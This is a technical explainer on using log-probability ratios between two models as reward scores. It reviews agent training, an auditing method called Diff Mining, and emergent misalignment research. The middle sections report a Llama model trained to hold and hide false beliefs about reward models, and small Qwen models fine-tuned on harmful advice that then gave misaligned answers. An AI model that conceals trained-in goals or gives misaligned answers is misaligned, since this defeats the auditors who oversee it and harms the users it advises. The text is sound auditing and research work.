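*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-ratio by turn for agents that take several actions in an environment. It gives more weight to turns whose average token probability under the reference model is below a threshold. The paper illustrates this with a failed run in which the agent went wrong because of its two least confident turns. Low confidence can also mark a good but unusual action, so the weight reflects unfamiliarity more than error. The weighted sum is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions,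 so it isn't an implicit reward in DPO's sense.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, their method averaged 90.1 on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home. It averaged 89.3 without the turn weights, and DPO averaged 86.6. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the three scores, in the same order, were 64.5, 63.9 and 62.8. The weights therefore added less than a point on each, about as much as scores varied between runs. Most of the lead over DPO came from the change of loss, which they adapted from the imitation method of Xiao and colleagues.

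### The ratio as a measure of what training changed

Some researchers use the log-ratio without making any claim about preference. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out what a model was fine-tuned to do. The method runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text and compares their logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each position, the difference in logits equals the token's log-ratio plus a constant, so both rank the vocabulary in the same order. The method takes the 100 tokens that gained most at each position and counts how often each one appears. About 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, are enough.

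One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, although the texts were unrelated to them. "Chocolate" was near the top because the model had learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. "Kotlin", a programming language, was there because the model had learned that they penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code. Both tokens had high log-ratios, so the ratio showed what the training was about, but not whether reward models supposedly favoured or penalised it.

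The choice of text also affects what the method finds. With Spanish text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. In another model, fine-tuned on false claims about baking and code comments, one group of boosted tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs, but an auditor without it would have to work out what a token such as "Kotlin" indicated. The method also needs two models that share a tokenizer.

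A high ratio doesn't mean that an answer is good, as training on harmful material shows most clearly. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside these fields, 27% to 35% of the models' answers were coherent but misaligned.

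They also scored fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned. For each answer, they averaged the log-ratio to the original model over the answer's tokens, then subtracted the aligned answer's average from the misaligned answer's.

| Fine-tuned on | Discovery pairs where the misaligned answer scored higher | Average gap per token | Validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 50 of 50 | 0.45 | 9 of 10 |
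| Financial advice | 50 of 50 | 0.47 | 9 of 10 |
| Extreme sports | 49 of 50 | 0.41 | 9 of 10 |

If both answers have 100 tokens, a gap of 0.45 per token is a log-ratio gap of 45. If we interpreted this gap as a difference in DPO reward with β = 0.1, we would predict that 99% of people prefer the misaligned answer.

The near-perfect counts partly reflect how the pairs were made. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, and Haseeb and Tahir selected them after checking their alignment, coherence and meaning. They acknowledge that this may favour the medical model's way of writing. That bias doesn't easily explain the other two models' results, but those models learned from similar data and may share some of the medical model's habits. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a benign medical model as a control, which would have been a useful comparison, but they don't report this shift for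 it.

### Decide whether two models give a usable score

The developer should first list every training stage between the denominator model and the numerator model. If preference training is the only one, the ratio is an ordinary implicit reward, and the checks on its labels, reference and fit apply. Any other stage adds its own log-ratio, which may be unrelated to preference. If there are checkpoints between the two models, each is worth trying as the denominator, since the wrong reference can add differences to the score that are larger than the preference itself. Two models trained from different base models are a poor choice for this score.

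The next step is to collect about 500 pairs of complete answers from the intended use, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. People or an independent judge should label the pairs, and neither of the two models should have written the answers. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points. On these pairs, the score has to beat both the numerator's log-probability alone and a rule that always picks the longer answer. Accuracy should be calculated separately for each kind of prompt, because an acceptable average can hide a category near 50%, as it did for safety when the score compared the fine-tuned model with its base.

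Listing the tokens whose log-probability rose most in training can suggest which other traits the score rewards. In some of the test pairs, the worse answer should have those traits.

A pair of models that passes can rank answers to the same prompt, but the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning unless preference training fixed the value of β. To turn gaps into probabilities, the developer can use half of the labelled pairs to find the constant k for which σ(k × gap) best matches the labels, then check it on the other half. Scores for tokens, steps or turns need a separate test on answers with marked errors, because a ratio can rank whole answers well and still give a low score to the wrong step.
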